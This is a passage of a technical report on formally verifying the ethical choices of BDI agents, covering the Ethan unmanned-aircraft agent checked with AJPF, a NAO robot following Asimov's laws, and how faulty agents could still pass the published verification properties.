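The agent uses its record of past attempts to detect when a plan isn't working. If it has carried out a plan and still has the goal, that plan is no longer available, and the agent moves on to the next one or calls the planner.

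The agent sends the planner its current goal and a list of the concerns that apply in the current context, but not their ranks. It could instead send the whole policy and let the planner return the single best plan, but Dennis and colleagues decided against this because an operator might want to keep the policy private. Their choice also helps with verification. Dennis and Fisher point out that planning and learning systems are inherently hard to verify, but in Ethan the planner only proposes plans, and the part of the system that AJPF can examine makes the ethical choice. However, the agent accepts the planner's labels without checking them.

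The researchers wrote a stand-in planner for each of the prototype's scenarios rather than building a general one. Each stand-in returns a fixed list of plans. The scenarios came from conversations with a retired Royal Air Force fast-jet navigator and a holder of a UK private pilot's licence.

### Brake failure on the runway

An unmanned aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead of it. There are runway lights on both sides, and an airport worker has strayed onto the ground to the right.

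Before the failure, the agent checks the vehicle's sensors, asks for a normal take-off route if all is well, and hands that route to the control system. A rule lets the agent infer that all is well as long as it does not believe that the brakes have failed. When the failure registers, the agent loses the belief that all is well. The guards of the remaining take-off plans require this belief, so none of those plans applies. The agent then calls the planner, which returns three plans.

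| Plan | Concerns at risk | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | damage to own aircraft; collision with airport hardware | 1, 2 |
| Turn right | damage to own aircraft; collision with people | 1, 3 |
| Continue straight on | collision with a manned aircraft | 4 |

Continuing straight on is the only plan with a rank 4 violation, so it is the worst of the three. Turning right has a rank 3 violation and turning left does not, so the agent turns left, off the runway and through the lights.

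The plan order ranks plans by the severity of their violations first and the number second, so the agent accepts two mild violations to avoid a grave one. An agent that only counted violations would have gone straight on, because that plan has just one.

The paper's program listing for this example reverses the ranks of the four concerns, so that damage to the agent's own aircraft has rank 4 and a collision with a manned aircraft has rank 1. With those ranks, the agent would follow the plan order as defined and fly straight at the manned aircraft. The reversal is probably a slip in the listing, because the reported result fits the ranks in the paper's text, and the listing for the next scenario numbers its concerns in the same direction as the text. Such a slip is easy to make because a bare number doesn't show which end of the scale is worse.

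The runway policy is also inconsistent with the general policy. The general policy treats damaging property as less serious than damaging yourself, but the runway policy treats damaging airport hardware as worse than damaging your own aircraft. Swapping the two ranks would not change the outcome, since turning left would still raise no concern above rank 2. AJPF cannot detect such a discrepancy because the program does not record which abstract concern each concrete one comes from, so a person has to compare the two lists.

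### An intruder that keeps coming

In another scenario, the aircraft is cruising through civil airspace when an unknown aircraft approaches head-on. Its pilot may be malicious or just badly trained. The Rules of the Air require a turn to the right, and the agent's own library contains a plan that does this: request a route, follow it, and wait briefly for the effect.

The intruder's arrival also changes the context. When the sensor reports an aircraft head-on, the agent replaces its belief that it is cruising with a belief that it is in an emergency-avoidance phase, which has its own concerns. It adopts the goal of avoiding a collision and counts that goal as achieved once it no longer believes an intruder is ahead.

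The turn to the right fails because the intruder is still approaching. The agent has now used up its only plan for this goal, so it calls the planner. Four concerns apply in this phase:

- φ₁, breaking the turn-right rule (rank 2)
- φ₂, breaking the rule on staying above 500 feet (rank 2)
- φ₃, colliding with objects on the ground (rank 3)
- φ₄, colliding with an aircraft (rank 4)

The planner offers three plans:

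| Plan | Concerns at risk | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | φ₁ | 2 |
| Make an emergency landing | φ₂, φ₃, φ₄ | 2, 3, 4 |
| Return to base | φ₄ | 4 |

The agent first tries turning left, the least unethical plan, but the intruder matches the turn. The two remaining plans both risk a collision with an aircraft, so they tie at rank 4. At rank 3, landing has one violation and returning to base has none, so the agent returns to base. This works in the researchers' scenario.

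Under this policy, the agent first obeys the legal rule, because the library plan is the only one it has at that point. Afterwards it treats breaking the rule as a fairly mild violation, so the rule does not have absolute priority. People expect roughly the same of a human pilot.

### Turning plans into beliefs

One run of the scenario shows that the agent can choose well. To check every run, Dennis and colleagues needed a property that compares the plan the agent selected with those it didn't select. AJPF's property language has no operator for the plans an agent was considering or the concerns they violate. It also has no variables, so it cannot directly express "every other plan".

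To solve this, the researchers altered Ethan so that, as it runs, it adds beliefs about the agent's own deliberation. These beliefs record which plans apply, which the agent has already tried, and which concerns each plan violates. Whenever the agent selects a plan that violates φ, it also acquires the belief concern(φ).

They then added rules from which the agent can draw conclusions about these records. In slightly simplified notation, with P for a plan and L for a list of concerns, the rules are:

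```
untried(P)        if  applicable(P) and not already_tried(P)
some_plan_avoids(L)
                  if  untried(P) and P violates nothing in L
others_violate(L) if  not some_plan_avoids(L)
```

The last rule expresses "every untried plan violates something in L" as "there is no untried plan that violates nothing in L". Rules of this kind work well for finding an example, so the agent looks for an untried plan that violates nothing in L and accepts the claim if it finds none. The claim is therefore also true when no untried plans remain.

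With these beliefs in place, a property can compare plans without using variables. Its general form is

□( **B**(aircraft, concern(φ)) ⇒ **B**(aircraft, others_violate(L)) )

In words, whenever the agent has selected a plan that violates φ, every plan it has not yet tried violates at least one concern in the list L. There is one property for each concern, and each has its own list:

| If the selected plan violates | every untried plan must violate one of |
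|---|---|
| φ₁ | φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, φ₄ |
| φ₂ | φ₂, φ₃, φ₄ |
| φ₃ | φ₃, φ₄ |
| φ₄ | φ₄ |

Each list contains the concern itself and those after it, which are as bad or worse. The second list should also include φ₁, which has the same rank as φ₂. Without it, the property would report an error if the agent chose a plan that violates only φ₂ while one that violates only φ₁ was available, even though the policy allows that choice. This false alarm doesn't arise here because none of the three plans violates only φ₂.

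In the intruder scenario, the agent believes concern(φ₁) when it turns left. The landing and the return to base are still untried, and both violate φ₄, which is in the list for φ₁. When the agent then returns to base, it believes concern(φ₄), and the remaining plan, the landing, also violates φ₄. If the return to base also fails, only the landing is left, so there is no better plan that would make it false to say the agent chose the least unethical one.

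Suppose a faulty version of the agent returned to base before trying the left turn. It would believe concern(φ₄) even though turning left, which it had not tried, violated only φ₁. The last property in the table would fail, and AJPF would print the run.

### The 2013 result

During the check, the intruder could appear or disappear at any point, so AJPF explored runs in which each of the planner's plans succeeded and runs in which it failed. All four properties held. Checking each one took between 21 and 25 seconds on a 3.06 GHz iMac with 4 GB of memory, and the search covered 54 states.

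The search was very small. It was also slow, at roughly 0.4 seconds per state, though starting the tools probably took part of that time. The result covers one scenario, with one policy and three plans whose labels never change. The paper works through the brake failure as an example but does not report checking it.

Dennis and colleagues write that the agent performs an unethical action only if the other available actions are "even less ethical", and Dennis and Fisher later say similarly that all the other options were worse. This claims slightly more than the four properties do, because they also allow the other actions to be equally bad. The properties also do not cover every comparison in the plan order. Dennis and colleagues say they would need further properties of a similar kind to establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical option.

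The researchers call their work preliminary and have a reservation about the added beliefs. Since an agent's choice of plan depends on its beliefs, adding beliefs purely for verification may change the behaviour being checked. Nothing suggests that this happened in Ethan. Still, keeping the beliefs in the finished aircraft would leave it with code it doesn't need for flying, while removing them would mean that the program that flies differs from the one AJPF checked, which weakens one of the main arguments for program model checking. A better solution would be to extend AJPF's property language so that it could refer to plans and concerns directly, but the researchers considered this outside the scope of their work.

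The properties also depend on accurate records. If the interpreter recorded the wrong concerns for a plan, AJPF would compare those, and the properties could hold for an agent that had chosen badly.

### Wider checks in 2016

The 2013 check does not show whether the agent would choose as well from a different set of plans. The 2016 study dealt with this by varying more of the input. Dennis describes three ways the researchers made the search split into branches.

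One check used plans that had only labels, not names or contents. AJPF tried every combination of violated concerns and checked that the aircraft always selected the least unethical plan. This is the most general of the checks because it doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what might go wrong with an aircraft. It tests only the selection mechanism.

The researchers also checked a forced landing by keeping the plans and their consequences fixed while varying which plans were available. They confirmed that the aircraft would land on a road only if no empty field was available. Dennis and Fisher class this as a scenario check of the rules, not the code.

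Finally, they fixed the plans, their consequences and their availability, and varied whether each plan succeeded. This setup resembles the 2013 check of the intruder scenario. It tests the agent's memory as well as its ranking, because after each failure the agent has to exclude the plans it has tried and choose from the rest.

Dennis and colleagues conclude that they can formally verify that the agent executes the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs", which include the planner's labels.

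Other researchers can repeat these checks. The code is part of the MCAPL framework, which also contains AJPF and the toolkit for building interpreters. A literature review described the framework as unmaintained, but Dennis disputes this in the 2021 slides *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, pointing to the framework's annual releases. Dennis and Fisher's textbook, *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, has a chapter covering Ethan's code and an example verification.

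The 2013 paper leaves open how well the approach scales, and the check with anonymous plans is vulnerable to state explosion. Four plans and four concerns give 65,536 cases for a single choice, the same number as four actions with four possible bad outcomes. A fifth concern raises this to more than a million. An aircraft's planner might well propose a dozen routes, which would produce far more cases.

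## Does a robot's decision module apply its laws in the right order?

The aircraft in the Ethan study was hypothetical, but Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used a physical robot in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. They wrote the robot's ethical decision-making as a BDI agent in Python, which many roboticists already use, checked the agent with AJPF, and then ran the robot in a small arena. They believe it is the first formally verified ethical robot, although a footnote limits the claim to a simple laboratory scenario.

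The robot has a short list of laws in strict order of importance. The researchers wanted to know whether it could ever put a less important law ahead of a more important one.

### A layer between tasks and actions

Most robot controllers have roughly three layers. The top layer sets a goal, such as fetching a drink. The middle layer breaks the goal into tasks, such as going to the fridge, and the bottom layer turns each task into movements. Bremner and colleagues put an ethical layer between the middle and bottom ones. It receives the tasks the controller proposes and passes on the most ethical one. In their experiments, every task is to walk to a particular place.

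The ethical layer has four modules. The first simulates each task to predict how it would turn out. It assumes that a human walks in a straight line towards some object, doesn't know which objects are dangerous, and stops on coming within half a metre of the robot. From the simulated paths it works out five numbers for each task:

- how close the human gets to danger
- how close the robot gets to danger
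- how close the robot gets to its objective
- how far the robot walks
- how long the robot waits at the meeting point before the human arrives

The second module, a planner, handles cases where the robot would allow harm by doing nothing. Arkin's ethical governor could only veto actions, which doesn't help if a person is walking towards danger and none of the proposed tasks would stop them. The planner then proposes three points on the person's predicted path where the robot could stand in the way. One is the earliest point the robot can reach in time, and the other two are evenly spaced further along. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that this method suits their arena and doesn't generalise well.

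The third module compares the tasks and picks one. This is the BDI agent, and the only part that AJPF checked.

The fourth module keeps a log. Winfield and Jirotka had earlier proposed that robots should carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. The ethical layer makes a new decision about once a second, and each time the log records the positions of the robots and objects, the tasks under consideration and the numbers predicted for each. It also records the agent's beliefs, the rule it executed and the result of every comparison. An investigator can therefore compare the robot's predictions with where everyone actually went, and work out whether a mistake came from the prediction or the decision.

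### Asimov's laws as a test code

The researchers used the three laws that Isaac Asimov invented for his science fiction. The first forbids a robot to injure a human or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. The third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the other two.

Bremner and colleagues chose these laws because they are simple and well known, and because there is no agreed code of ethics for robots, but they don't recommend the laws. One known defect is that the laws give no guidance when two people are in danger and the robot can save only one. The experiments avoid this by having only one human.

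The researchers added two minor rules for choosing between tasks that are equally good under all three laws. If the human is far from danger, the robot should prefer the task with the longest wait at the meeting point, since arriving early allows for errors in the prediction. If the human is close to danger, it should prefer the shortest walk, because a walking robot may fall over.

### Comparing two tasks

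The decision module compares two tasks as follows:

1. The better task is the one that leaves the human farther from danger.
2. If the tasks tie on that, the better one takes the robot closer to the place where a human ordered it to go.
3. If they still tie, the better one leaves the robot farther from danger.
4. If they tie on all three laws, the better one has the shorter walk when the human is close to danger, or the longer wait when the human is not.

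Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, looking at the second letter only when the first letters match.

Two predicted distances are almost never exactly equal, so with a plain comparison the first law would settle nearly every choice and the robot would hardly ever take an order into account. Each law therefore has a threshold beyond which a task is good enough. Two tasks that are both good enough tie on that law, and otherwise the better distance wins. The thresholds also stop small changes in the sensor readings from having too great an effect on the robot's behaviour. (The formula printed for the thresholds seems to have its signs reversed. The description here follows the paper's explanation in words.)

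Suppose a task is good enough if it leaves the human at least 1.5 metres from danger, and obedient enough if the robot ends within 0.5 metres of the place it was told to go. The distances below are invented.

| Task | Human's distance from danger | Robot's distance from the ordered place |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2.0 m | 1.2 m |
| Y | 1.6 m | 0.3 m |
| Z | 1.4 m | 0.3 m |

Z ranks below X and Y under the first law. X and Y tie because both are good enough, so the robot applies the second law and chooses Y, even though X would keep the human farthest from danger.

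Below the threshold, the robot applies the order of its laws much more strictly. If X left the human at 1.40 metres and Y at 1.39, the robot would choose X because of that one centimetre, however badly X disobeyed the command. Ethan, by contrast, checks only whether a plan violates a concern, not how badly.

The robot's ethics depend partly on its thresholds. Bremner and colleagues point out that a high threshold for the robot's own distance from danger would make it more likely to protect itself.

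### When no task is best

The module selects a task only if it beats every other task. If no task does, the module selects nothing. For a best task to exist, the comparison must be antisymmetric, so that two different tasks never beat each other, and transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

A programmer can easily write a comparison that looks sensible but isn't transitive. Suppose the programmer replaced the fixed threshold with a margin, so that two tasks tie under the first law whenever their distances differ by less than 30 centimetres. Tasks A, B and C leave the human 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 metres from danger, and the second law ranks A above B and B above C. C beats A under the first law. A and B tie under the first law, as do B and C, so the second law decides both pairs, and A beats B and B beats C. Each task loses to one of the others, so the module selects nothing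 while the human walks towards the danger.

A fixed threshold avoids this. In the supplement to their paper, Bremner and colleagues prove informally that their comparison is antisymmetric and transitive. The proof requires that if two tasks tie under a law, any third task that beats one also beats the other. The 30-centimetre margin breaks this condition, since A and B tie, but C beats A and only ties with B.

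The proof also assumes that no two tasks have the same value on any measure. The supplement uses this assumption to show that the comparison is antisymmetric, although a strict "less than" is antisymmetric without it. The assumption matters more for ensuring that a best task exists. If two tasks tie under all three laws and need equally long walks, neither beats the other, and the module may select nothing. Bremner and colleagues leave removing the assumption to future work.

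### From Python to a model

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* describes an earlier version of this robot. The researchers had to rebuild its decision code by hand before AJPF could check it, and they found it hard to extract an accurate model of the ethical reasoning from a large Python program. For the new robot they wrote BDIPython, a library for writing BDI agents in Python. It keeps the agent's reasoning separate from the surrounding code, and roboticists don't have to learn an unfamiliar BDI language or connect it to their own programs.

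A BDIPython agent stores its beliefs in a dictionary, Python's structure for pairing names with values. If the name `danger_close` has the value 1, the agent believes that danger is close. If the value of `task` is a list of three labels, the agent believes that each label is an available task. A rule consists of two Python functions, one for the guard and one for the body. In each reasoning cycle, the agent updates its beliefs, then executes the first rule whose guard is true.

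BDIPython supports goals, but the decision module doesn't use any, because it isn't trying to bring about an outcome of its own. It is a BDI agent only in the limited sense that it applies rules to explicit beliefs. In outline, its two rules for choosing a task are:

```
guard:  believe danger_close, and task x beats every other task
        (shorter walk breaks ties)
body:   add the belief current_task(x)

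guard:  do not believe danger_close, and task x beats every other task
        (longer wait breaks ties)
body:   add the belief current_task(x)
```

The layer below reads the belief `current_task` and carries out that task.

To check these rules, Bremner and colleagues wrote a parser that turns the Python code into the Java data structures that the AIL uses for agents, and a Java interpreter that follows BDIPython's reasoning cycle. AJPF can then run the agent like any other.

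The parser can't handle arbitrary Python, so the programmer has to accept some restrictions:

- The body of a rule must be a plain sequence of steps, without loops or "if" statements.
- A guard may only combine beliefs and goals using "and", "or" and "not", or call a comparison function.
- A comparison function must be a series of nested "if" statements, each testing a combination of simple expressions.

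The translation treats each of those simple expressions as a single unit. For example, one might test whether task 1 is better for the human than task 2. On the robot, Python code evaluates this by comparing two distances with each other and with the threshold. In the model, the verification environment supplies the value, just as it would supply a sensor reading. The agent stores these values in a separate "calculation base", which it consults when evaluating a guard.

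AJPF checks that the module uses Python's answers in the right order, but not that Python calculates them correctly. Leaving out the arithmetic also keeps the model finite. The robot's predecessor combined all its measures into a single score, which was harder to check and explain.

With this translation, AJPF runs a Java representation of the robot's program instead of the program itself. Python has no official formal semantics (a mathematical definition of what each instruction does), so the researchers had to define how a BDIPython agent behaves. They admit that their approach has AJPF's limited search capacity without the benefit of checking the executable code. For full assurance, they recommend a model checker that works on Python directly, or a version of AJPF for Jython, which runs Python programs on the Java virtual machine.

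Still, an automatic translation avoids the errors people make when copying a program by hand, and a programmer can repeat it after every change. The tool is still available in the MCAPL framework, although *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024* (Dennis, 2024) lists it among the components it doesn't document.

### What AJPF checked

Bremner and colleagues checked the version of the module that applies when a human has given an order, since the second law has no effect without one. They wrote one property for each law. Below, *x* ≺ *y* means that task *x* is better than task *y* in the respect given by the label. The label "human" refers to the human's distance from danger, "order" to the robot's distance from the ordered place, and "robot" to the robot's distance from danger.

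First law: □( **B**(current_task(task1)) ⇒ ¬**P**(task2 ≺human task1) )

Second law: □( **B**(current_task(task1)) ∧ **P**(task2 ≺order task1) ⇒ **P**(task1 ≺human task2) )

Third law: □( **B**(current_task(task1)) ∧ **P**(task2 ≺robot task1) ⇒ **P**(task1 ≺order task2) ∨ **P**(task1 ≺human task2) )

Here the operator **P** refers to the answers in the calculation base instead of percepts. In words, if the module selects task 1, task 2 is not better for the human. If task 2 is more obedient, task 1 must be better for the human. If task 2 is safer for the robot, task 1 must be more obedient or better for the human.

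Together, the three properties mean that task 1 never loses to task 2 when the three laws are compared lexicographically. Other pairs of tasks need their own versions, which Bremner and colleagues say can be written the same way. None of the properties covers the minor rules about walking and waiting. The 2013 check of Ethan was less complete than this one.

The formulas above follow the paper's explanations because the printed formulas contain mistakes. The first has the two tasks the wrong way round, and the third swaps the human's danger with the robot's. All three also refer to a belief named `current_plan`, while the module adds one named `current_task`. These may just be slips in the paper, but the mismatched name would matter if it were also in the files that AJPF read, because "if the agent believes current_plan(task1), then ..." is trivially true of an agent that never has this belief.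 Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2019) deposited the verification files in a University of Liverpool archive, under the same title as the paper, so other researchers can check them for the mismatch.

With two tasks, AJPF verified all three properties in under a minute each. With three tasks, the researchers stopped the search after a week.

They also tried to verify a fourth property, that the module eventually selects some task. Without it, a module that never selected anything would pass, since the other three properties only restrict what it may select. AJPF quickly found a counterexample with three tasks. The verification environment generated its answers at random, so task 1 could be better for the human than task 2, task 2 better than task 3, and task 3 better than task 1. Real distances can't produce such a cycle, so the counterexample was a false alarm, and the paper reports no fault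 in the module.

To rule out such cases, the researchers restricted the environment so that the answers for each law were transitive and the module's overall comparison was transitive and antisymmetric. AJPF then verified in about three days that the module always selects a task. It also verified the other three properties. All the runs used a four-core 3.4 GHz iMac with 8 GB of memory.

| | Two tasks, any answers | Three tasks, restricted answers |
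|---|---|---|
| First law | 43 seconds | 64 hours 10 minutes |
| Second law | 48 seconds | 72 hours 33 minutes |
| Third law | 52 seconds | 76 hours 19 minutes |
| States in the model | 1,192 | 1,708,076 |

Bremner and colleagues warn that the assumptions behind a restricted environment are not guaranteed to hold. The second restriction needs particular care because it concerns the module's own comparison rather than the outside world. The three-task result therefore depends partly on the informal proof in the supplement.

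Dennis and Fisher later wrote that the result shows the implementation follows its stated ethical preferences, but not whether those preferences match what people value.

### How the inputs multiply

A third task made such a difference because it raised the number of pairs to compare from one to three. The module compares each pair under three laws, and each comparison has three possible answers: the first task is better, the second is better, or they tie. One pair therefore has up to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations of answers. Three tasks have up to 27³ combinations, and four tasks, which form six pairs, have up to 27⁶.

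Many of these combinations are inconsistent, like the circle of three tasks above. Far fewer remain if each law has to rank all the tasks from best to worst, with ties allowed. There are 13 such rankings of three tasks, so three laws have 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 combinations. Both counts were calculated for this report and do not come from the paper. They leave out the walking and waiting comparisons and the belief that danger is close.

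| Tasks | Pairs | All combinations | Consistent rankings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 27 | 27 |
| 3 | 3 | 19,683 | 2,197 |
| 4 | 6 | 387,420,489 | 421,875 |
| 5 | 10 | about 206 trillion | 158,340,421 |

Bremner and colleagues restricted the inputs somewhat less tightly than the last column does, so their search was larger than necessary. But even the smallest possible set of inputs grows too quickly for a tool that took almost three days for three tasks.

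The row for five tasks matters because the robot sometimes has to compare that many. Bremner and colleagues argue that checking three is enough, since the planner adds three tasks when the human is in danger. However, the decision module adds these to the two tasks the controller has already proposed, and in the experiments it compares all five. The module compares tasks in pairs, so it would be surprising if it behaved correctly with three and not with five, but AJPF did not check this.

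### Two robots in an arena

The researchers used two NAO robots, which are small humanoids. One played a human and simply walked towards its objective, while the other ran the ethical layer. The arena measured 3 by 2.5 metres and contained two objects on the far side, A and B. The researchers designated A as dangerous and B as safe. Four cameras tracked the robots' positions.

A robot counted as having encountered danger if it came within 1 metre of A. The decision module used a more cautious threshold of 1.5 metres, for both the stand-in human and the ethical robot, to allow for errors in its predictions. Its threshold for reaching an objective was 0.5 metres. The ethical robot moved at about 4 centimetres per second and the stand-in human at about 2, so the ethical robot had time to get in the way.

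| Experiment | Stand-in human | Ethical robot's objective | What the ethical robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | stood still | A, its own goal | went to B |
| Obedience | stood still | A, by order | went to A |
| Save human | headed for A | B, its own goal | intercepted the human, then went to B |
| Save human and obey | headed for A | A, by order | intercepted the human, then went to A |
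| Save human, with minor rules | headed for A | B, its own goal | intercepted the human nearer to A, then went to B |

The first two experiments differ only in whether the robot's objective was an order. The robot protected itself by abandoning the objective when it was not an order, but walked to within half a metre of the dangerous object when it was.

In the third experiment, the log shows how the laws worked together. The module compared five tasks: going to A, going to B, and standing at each of three points on the human's path. Going to A, going to B, or standing at the farthest of the three points would have let the human get too close to danger. The other two points would have kept the human safe but put the robot inside its own danger threshold. They tied under the first law, and the second didn't apply because nobody had given an order. Under the third law, the robot chose the nearer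 point, which kept it farther from A.

In the last experiment, the researchers switched on the rules about walking and waiting. They also reduced both danger thresholds to 1 metre, because the arena was otherwise too small for these rules to make a difference. Two of the interception points were now safe for both robots, so the module chose the one with the longer wait.

The trials test the parts of the robot that AJPF left out, including the simulation, the planner, the distance calculations and the link to the motors. Some of these were visibly inaccurate. In the third experiment the simulation's travel times were wrong, and the ethical robot approached the human from the side instead of meeting it on its path. It still intercepted the human because it made a new plan every second. In the last experiment the wait was longer, so the robot arrived in time to stand on the human's path.

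Bremner and colleagues show one trial of each experiment and describe it as representative of several with the same settings. They don't say how many there were or how often the robot succeeded, so we can't estimate how likely an interception is to fail. The conditions were also favourable, because the stand-in human walked slowly and in a straight line towards an object, as the robot's simulation assumed. A real person might turn round or speed up.

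The trials don't test quite the same rules as the formal check. AJPF checked the module with both a human order and the minor rules in force. Two of the five trials included an order and a third used the minor rules, but none combined them. The rule favoring a shorter walk when the human is close to danger did not determine the outcome of any trial.

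## Can a faulty agent pass the check?

A model checker tests only the properties people write for it, and only on the part of the system it runs. An agent can therefore pass despite a mistake that no property describes or a mistake in code outside the model. The three cases below use hypothetical faulty agents to show how this could happen with the aircraft and the robot. They come from applying the published definitions by hand, not from the researchers' results or new runs of AJPF.

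### Two plans with the same worst outcome

In the intruder scenario, turning left breaks only the turn-right rule (φ₁, rank 2), and returning to base risks hitting an aircraft (φ₄, rank 4). An emergency landing carries the same risk and also violates two milder concerns (φ₂ and φ₃). A correct agent turns left first, returns to base if that fails, and lands only if both have failed.

A faulty agent can satisfy all four properties that Dennis and colleagues verified. For example, it might turn left and then, when the intruder matches the turn, choose the emergency landing. This breaks the plan order, because returning to base has the same worst risk as landing but avoids two of its violations. When the agent selects the landing, it acquires the beliefs concern(φ₂), concern(φ₃) and concern(φ₄). The property for each of these concerns requires every untried plan to violate something in that property's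 list. The only untried plan is the return to base, which violates φ₄, and φ₄ is in all three lists.

AJPF explores the runs in which the left turn fails, so it would reach the state in which the agent chooses wrongly. It would report no violation because no property rules that state out.

An agent can try the three plans in six orders:

| Order | Follows the plan order? | The four published properties |
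|---|---|---|
| Left, base, landing | Yes | All hold |
| Left, landing, base | **No** | **All hold** |
| Base first, then the others in either order | No | The one for φ₄ fails |
| Landing first, then the others in either order | No | Those for φ₂, φ₃ and φ₄ fail |

An agent that returns to base first fails the check because the left turn, which does not violate φ₄, is still untried. The check catches four of the five wrong orders. It misses the fifth because the properties together compare plans only by their worst violations, while the plan order breaks ties by comparing milder violations.

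A programmer could easily write this faulty agent by using a selection function that compares plans only by their worst violation and takes the first plan in the list when there is a tie. After the left turn fails, the landing and the return to base tie at rank 4. The planner's list in the paper has the landing first, so the agent lands. In the brake-failure scenario, the three plans have different worst violations, so the same function picks the right plan.

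The 2013 paper has a third scenario, in which the fuel system reports that fuel is low and the agent cannot find a safe place to land. The planner then offers three unsafe ones:

| Landing site | Concerns at risk | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | critical infrastructure; objects on the ground; 500-feet rule; own aircraft | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Field with people in it | people; 500-feet rule | 5, 2 |
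| Empty public road | critical infrastructure; 500-feet rule | 4, 2 |

The road is the correct choice. It ties with the first field at rank 4, but the first field also violates a concern of rank 3. The faulty function stops at the tie and takes the first site in the list, so the aircraft lands among the power lines. Dennis and colleagues do not report checking this scenario. If someone wrote properties for it following the pattern of the other four, the faulty choice would pass, because each of the other sites violates a concern of rank 4 or 5. Those properties would still catch an agent that landed among the people, because the road violates nothing of rank 5.

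Ties like these are fairly common. In the intruder scenario, a plan can violate any of 16 combinations of the four concerns, so there are 256 possible lists of two plans. The faulty function picks the worse plan in 33 of them, or about 13%. When the list for φ₂ includes φ₁, as it should, the four properties hold in all 33 of these cases.

### A property that breaks the tie

Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their four properties need supplementing. Here is one that catches the faulty landing:

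□( **B**(aircraft, concern(φ₃)) ∧ **B**(aircraft, concern(φ₄)) ⇒ **B**(aircraft, others_violate([φ₃])) )

This property requires that if the agent has selected a plan that violates both φ₃ and φ₄, every untried plan also violates φ₃. (The existing property for φ₄ already requires every untried plan to violate φ₄.) When the faulty agent selects the landing, the return to base is untried and does not violate φ₃, so the property fails. The property holds for a correct agent because it lands only when it has no other plan left to try.

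Covering the whole plan order takes one formula for each combination of concerns that the selected plan might violate. For example, if the selected plan violates only φ₁ and φ₂, an untried plan is no better only if it violates φ₃, φ₄, or both φ₁ and φ₂. The belief rule others_violate can express this in two parts: every untried plan violates something in [φ₁, φ₃, φ₄], and every untried plan violates something in [φ₂, φ₃, φ₄]. Four concerns need 15 such formulas, excluding the case where the selected plan violates nothing. Eight concerns would need 255, and whoever wrote them would probably make a mistake.

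Trying more inputs does not make up for a weak property. The 2016 check with anonymous plans must have included many ties, but Dennis's slides describing it do not give its formula. A formula that expressed the full plan order would catch the faulty function, while one that compared only the worst violations would pass it on every combination.

### Ranks in the wrong order

The second case starts from the 2013 paper's program listing for the brake failure. The ranks in that listing are reversed, so the agent would continue straight into the manned aircraft.

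Whether a check would catch this fault depends on where the verifier gets the lists in the properties. A verifier who takes them from the program's own ranks will put hitting a manned aircraft at the least serious end. The resulting property allows the agent to hit a manned aircraft as long as every untried plan violates at least one of the four concerns. Turning left and turning right both violate at least one, so the property holds.

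A verifier who starts from the written policy will find nothing on it worse than hitting a manned aircraft, and will write a list with a single entry:

□( **B**(aircraft, concern(manned_aircraft)) ⇒ **B**(aircraft, others_violate([manned_aircraft])) )

This fails on the first run, because turning left is untried and puts no manned aircraft at risk.

The published properties for the intruder scenario name each concern separately, as this formula does. Naming them helps only if the names come from the policy, not the program. Mermet takes the safer approach in *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems* by deriving the properties from the ethical rule that orders the conflicting moral rules. The verifier then proves that the agent's behaviour satisfies them.

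The reversed ranks are a discrepancy in the printed listings and do not show that the program had a bug. The paper reports that both agents turned left, but no single reading of the numbers produces that result in both listings. If higher numbers are worse, the agent on the runway hits the manned aircraft. If lower numbers are worse, the agent facing the intruder returns to base before it tries turning left. At least one listing therefore probably differs from the code that ran. The public mcapl repository includes the ethical variant of Gwendolen, and checking the source code would give better evidence than either listing.

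### Writing the ranking twice

Both of these faults show up if somebody writes a second, simpler version of the ranking and compares its answers with the agent's. This reference function can be slow and plain. For the intruder scenario, it might look like this:

```
policy, worst first:
  1. collision with an aircraft
  2. collision with objects on the ground
  3. turn-right rule, 500-feet rule      (equally bad)

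score(plan):
  count the plan's violations on each line of the policy

acceptable(plans):
  return every plan whose score comes first in dictionary order
```

The left turn scores (0, 0, 1), the return to base (1, 0, 0) and the landing (1, 1, 1). Comparing these scores from left to right gives the correct order. If the left turn has failed, only the return to base is acceptable, so an agent that lands does not match the function's result. The function uses the line numbers only as labels, not in arithmetic, so there is no scale that a programmer could reverse by mistake.

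To use this in AJPF, the verifier could have the function add a belief such as acceptable(landing) for each acceptable plan. The verifier would then check, for each plan, the property that the agent selects it only when it is acceptable. Three plans would need three properties, however many concerns the policy contains. Dennis and colleagues were uneasy about adding beliefs purely for verification, and the same worry applies here. To leave the agent's beliefs alone, the verifier could instead put the function in the verification environment and refer to its results with the operator **P**.

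The reference function and the agent's comparison code must be independent. If the reference function calls the agent's code, the check only compares that code with itself. If one person writes both, a misreading of the policy can end up in both. It is better for a second person to write the reference function from the written policy without looking at the program. When the two versions give different results, the policy may be unclear. For example, one programmer might follow the plan order in the 2013 paper and the other the order in Dennis's slides. These orders can rank two plans differently when several concerns share a rank. The owners would then have to decide which order they meant.

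### An error outside the model

The third case is the robot with Asimov's laws. AJPF checked how its decision module uses the comparisons between tasks, but not the Python code that computes those comparisons from predicted distances.

In the accepted manuscript by Bremner and colleagues, the formal definition of these comparisons appears to reverse the order described in the prose. For example, with a threshold of 1.5 metres, the prose ranks a task that leaves the human 1.8 metres from danger above one that leaves the human 0.5 metres from it. Under the printed definition, the second task wins, because a task wins if its distance is below the threshold and the other's is above it. The definitions for the robot's own safety and for its obedience have the same problem. Swapping the two tasks throughout the formula makes it match the prose.

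If the robot's code contained the definition as printed, the robot would leave people in danger, avoid the places it was ordered to go, and prefer to put itself at risk. AJPF would still verify the properties for all three laws. It would confirm that the module gives the first law's answer priority over the second's, and the second's priority over the third's, without access to the distances used to produce those answers.

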